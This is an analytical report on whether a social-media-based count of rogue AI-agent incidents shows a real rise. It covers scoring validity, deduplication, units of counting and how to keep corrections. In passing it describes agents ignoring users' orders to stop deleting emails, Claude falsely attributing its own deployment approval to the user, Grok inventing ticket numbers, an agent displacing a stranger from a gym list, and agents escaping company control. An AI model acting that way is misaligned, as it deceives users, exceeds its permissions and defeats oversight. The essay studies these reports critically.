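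To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus. This is decent evidence that the model scores posts much as an expert would. But the researchers chose the posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, and 52 posts are too few to measure a small false-positive rate. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be false positives.

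Removing duplicates greatly reduced the count. In February, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring repeated orders from its user, Summer Yue, to stop. This event accounted for 112 posts, an eighth of the posts that passed. To remove duplicates, the method groups posts with similar wording, then merges groups that name the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days.

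The count includes some duplicates. It treats five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although two describe the same deleted database, two describe the same deleted codebase, and one is a round-up of several companies' accidents. The database deletion appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025. If so, an event from before the study was counted twice, in October and in December.

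The software also made the opposite error, merging six unrelated cases of Claude deleting data, which a later review separated. The paper calls this review manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. The review covered only groups of three or more posts, so some pairs of separate events may still count as one. Such mergers become more likely as similar incidents become more common, which would make growth look slower than it is.

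### Mostly agents with a known user

The agents' own users usually posted these incidents. In one case, Claude wrote a message approving the deployment of a website, acted on it, and then claimed that the user had sent it. In another, Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist.

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its user the place. The agent was pursuing its user's goal by means the user hadn't approved. According to the article, software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, and most of the incidents did no significant harm.

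Few of these agents were rogue, because their users could usually stop them. Even the highest-scoring incident, MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer (an 8), was not the work of a rogue agent. The Observatory's name is therefore misleading. Its count could rise without any rogue agents, and it could stay flat while ownerless agents spread, because they have no users to post screenshots.

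### Is the 4.9-fold rise real?

The strongest evidence for a real rise is that incidents grew much faster than posts that passed the loose filter, which rose 1.7-fold. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a regression to the daily counts and found growth of about 47% a month. When they controlled for both kinds of discussion, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month, but the rise remained statistically significant. By this model, growing discussion accounts for more than a third of the growth rate, and the rest would still double the count about every three months. The adjustment may remove too much of the growth, because a striking incident creates discussion of its own.

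A constant rate of scoring errors can't explain the rise either. If all 65 incidents in the first month were false, the error rate would be 0.21% of that month's 31,159 filtered posts. At that rate, the last month's 53,449 posts would produce about 112 false incidents, not 319. Errors could explain the rise only if the error rate also increased, which is possible. Screenshots of coding agents probably became more common over the winter, and a coding agent that deletes the wrong file is easier to mistake for one that is scheming than a chatbot that gets a date wrong.

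Some transcripts may be staged. A link to a shared chat is hard to forge, but a user can steer a model into misbehaving through earlier messages or the settings. Screenshots are easy to edit, and they are often the only evidence from agents that work outside a chat window. The scoring instructions exclude jokes, advertising and implausible claims, which should catch crude fakes but not careful ones. But hoaxes would have to account for most of an extra 254 incidents a month to explain the rise, and there is no sign of hoaxing on that scale.

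User error and honest mistakes by the AI are a more serious problem. They cast doubt on the word "scheming" more than on the trend, because a rise in such accidents would still be a real trend, though not one in deception. Google's Antigravity coding agent, for example, deleted everything on a user's drive after being asked to clear the cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions may explain the most harmful cases better than hidden goals do.

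The largest unknown is the number of agents in use. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during these five months. If five times as many people were running agents in March as in October, incidents could have risen fivefold without any change in how a typical agent behaves. The researchers say that to measure how often agents misbehave, they would need the total number of interactions, which only the developers have. More people probably did encounter misbehaving AI, but it is unknown whether the average agent became worse.

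### The July doubling

IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August release, gives enough figures to put July in context. The table adds the two months from the original paper.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 – November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 – March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
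| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's rate was about the same as in late winter. The count nearly doubled because June was low, and the new record of 11.3 a day was only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5, in March. The regression's growth of 47% a month, projected forward from February, would have given about 60 incidents a day by mid-July. An account of the July rise as AI becoming harder to control would also have to explain why the rate halved between March and June.

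Press attention plausibly explains at least part of July's rise. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered the break-in along with similar events at Anthropic, and Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* dates a run of such stories to that month. A developer who has just read about rogue agents is more likely to notice odd behaviour, post about it, and use the alarmed words the Observatory searches for.

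Daily counts could show whether this explanation is right. If they were already climbing before July 16, the Hugging Face story can't have started the rise. If they jumped within a day or two of each big story, and many of the new posts described older events, publicity would be the more likely cause. The comparison with general discussion also needs repeating for July, but neither IT之家 nor Eastern Eye has reported one for that month.

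The AI Incident Database also grew, though more slowly. It added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 36% (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). These counts use the dates when editors added the records, and Atherton warns that the events did not all happen in the same three months, so the increase only weakly supports the Observatory's trend.

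### When a test or a definition makes the curve

Both problems have precedents in medicine. In the 2006 whooping cough scare at the New Hampshire hospital, most of the 134 suspected cases came from a quick genetic test. The staff really were coughing, so the cases looked plausible, and each positive result gave doctors more reason to test the next person. Laboratories ruled out an outbreak only after they tried instead to grow the bacterium from 192 samples and failed with all of them. About eight months after the scare began, staff learned that it had been a false alarm.

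The Observatory cannot check its cases the way a laboratory can by growing the bacterium. Its closest option would be to request full logs from a random sample of the people who posted screenshots and compare the two.

In China, a new definition of a case caused the jump. In February 2020, laboratories in Hubei province could not test everyone who appeared to have COVID-19, so the province began to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms and chest scans. On February 13 it reported 14,840 new cases, 13,332 of them from the new category, compared with 1,638 the day before. Under the old rule, the daily count would have fallen slightly, to 1,508. The authorities dropped the category a week later.

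Most of those patients probably did have the disease, so the new definition may well have been better. The mistake was reading the one-day jump as a surge in infections. Tsang and colleagues later estimated that if China had used the broad definition throughout and had enough tests, it would have counted about 232,000 cases by February 20 instead of the 55,508 reported.

A monitoring system that scores posts with a language model can change its definition unintentionally. A new model or a reworded prompt may pass more posts at the same nominal score of 5. The original 698 incidents are probably unaffected, because the researchers scored them with one model, which they chose after comparing it with others as recent as GPT-5.4, released in the last month of the study. A series that runs for years will need new models, and each change could produce a jump like Hubei's unless someone rescores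 the old posts.

### Two AI attacks that changed category

On August 26, 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment). The program used a language model to write its scripts. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. It thought PromptLock was probably a proof of concept and had seen no attacks that used it. In early September, it emerged that researchers at New York University had built the prototype and uploaded it while testing it.

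Anyone who counted criminal uses of AI from the headlines that August would have included PromptLock, which had no criminals and no victims. Only part of that record would have been wrong, because the program did use a language model, as ESET had said, and ESET kept its description of PromptLock as the first of its kind. In a database with separate fields for the technique, the actor and the victims, maintainers could correct the actor without changing the technique, whereas a single field for "AI attack" would force them to keep or delete the whole entry.

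*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from a cybersecurity group at MIT Sloan and the security vendor Safe Security, examined more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed 80.83% of them to threat actors that used AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper presented major gangs as users of AI without proof and included Emotet, malware that he said had not existed for years. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn.

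The figure would have been misleading even with perfect evidence about the gangs, because it included every attack by any gang that had used AI for something. If a gang had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all its attacks would be counted. The classification of roughly 2,260 incidents therefore depended on judgments about far fewer gangs, and a mistake about one busy gang could change the total by hundreds.

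### Accounts, agents, operators or incidents?

The withdrawn paper collected evidence by gang but reported results by attack. Counts of AI agents are prone to the same mistake, because one event can involve many accounts and agents but only one operator. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, for example, and Moltbook had 88 registered agents for every human owner.

The choice of unit can also reduce hundreds of cases to one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* counts the Observatory's July total as a single incident. At the other extreme, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Axios on "tens of thousands" of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating in September 2026. An episode in a company's logs may be one agent taking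 one unexpected step, so comparing that number with the Observatory's 1,664 incidents can't show how many the public missed.

An invented example shows how the choice of unit affects a trend. In June, 20 people each lose control of one agent, which uses one account, and there are 30 public posts about these incidents. The same thing happens in July, but a company also runs a faulty test three times and loses control of each run. The three runs involve 300 agents and 12 accounts, and there are 120 posts about them.

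| Unit | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 20 | 21 | +5% |
| Incidents | 20 | 23 | +15% |
| Accounts | 20 | 32 | +60% |
| Public posts | 30 | 150 | +400% |
| Agents | 20 | 320 | +1,500% |

All of these figures are valid. The number of agents helps estimate how much damage an event could do, and the number of accounts matters to a platform that has to suspend them. Incidents are probably the best unit for a trend, because a single large test can't dominate the series. Counting operators is a useful check, since it shows whether the problem is spreading to more people or recurring with the same ones.

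Counting incidents still requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. One workable rule is to count each continuous period of misbehaviour by agents that share an operator and a task as one incident. By that rule, the suspicious run that OpenAI's staff noticed in June 2026 and the July attack on Hugging Face are two incidents, although both came from the same test. Each entry should also list the number of agents, accounts and operators, so that readers who prefer another unit can recalculate the trend.

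### Keeping a count that can be corrected

These cases suggest several rules for counting rogue agents, the most basic of which is to keep the raw sightings, including those that failed the screening. Each record should include the post and its images, the time of collection, the search terms, the score, and the version of the model and prompt that produced the score. Posts disappear from X, so analysts can't rescore them later unless someone saved a copy. The Observatory sensibly removes usernames to protect people's privacy, but replacing them with coded identifiers would help show when one person had reported the same event twice.

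Every change of classification should then have a date and a reason, and the old entry should stay visible. A log for PromptLock might look like this:

| Date | Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Technique | A language model writes the malware's scripts | ESET's analysis of the samples |
| August 26, 2025 | Actor | Unknown | No evidence of who made it |
| August 26, 2025 | Victims | None known | ESET had seen no attacks |
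| Early September 2025 | Actor | University researchers | The makers identified themselves |

The log shows what an analyst could reasonably have believed in August, which matters when judging decisions made that month. It also shows how long corrections take. If they usually take two months, the latest two months of any chart should be marked as provisional.

When the definition or the scoring model changes, the publisher should recalculate past figures under the new rule. Suppose a new model finds 150 incidents in July and 140 when it rescores June's posts. Growth is then 7%, but comparing July with the old model's June count of 90 would give 67%. The publisher should keep the original June figure available next to the revised one, because people will already have quoted it. Totals also need a clear starting date. IT之家's headline assigns all 1,664 incidents to 2026, but its text gives the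 number only as a running total to August 9, and the Observatory's data start in October 2025.

Suspected human-run cases, delegated agents and undetermined cases should each have their own line on the chart. If an investigation finds that a person was behind 25 of July's 60 suspected rogue agents, deleting those 25 would make the problem appear to shrink. Moving them to another line shows that the sightings happened but were misclassified at first. If the human-run line rises after each famous incident, the news is probably prompting imitation and hoaxes, and analysts should be more suspicious of new sightings in those weeks.

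The hardest rule to follow is not to treat reports with a shared origin as independent confirmation. The Observatory's July total reached the OECD's monitor through a news story, so the OECD's entry is not evidence that the total is right. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, so the tracker and the database should agree about which incidents happened even if the reports are false. Each entry should therefore name the earliest known source, and a case with ten articles based on one original screenshot should count as having one source.

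Shared origins also distort estimates of how many incidents everyone has missed. Epidemiologists often estimate a total from the overlap between two independent lists:

total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

If list A has 300 incidents, list B has 100, and 20 appear on both, the estimated total is 300 × 100 ÷ 20 = 1,500. But if list B's editors copied 10 of those 20 from list A, they found only 90 independently, 10 of which are on list A, and the estimate should be 300 × 90 ÷ 10 = 2,700. The copying would have lowered the estimate by 1,200 incidents. Even the corrected figure is probably too low, because dramatic incidents tend to appear on every list, while quiet ones may appear on none.
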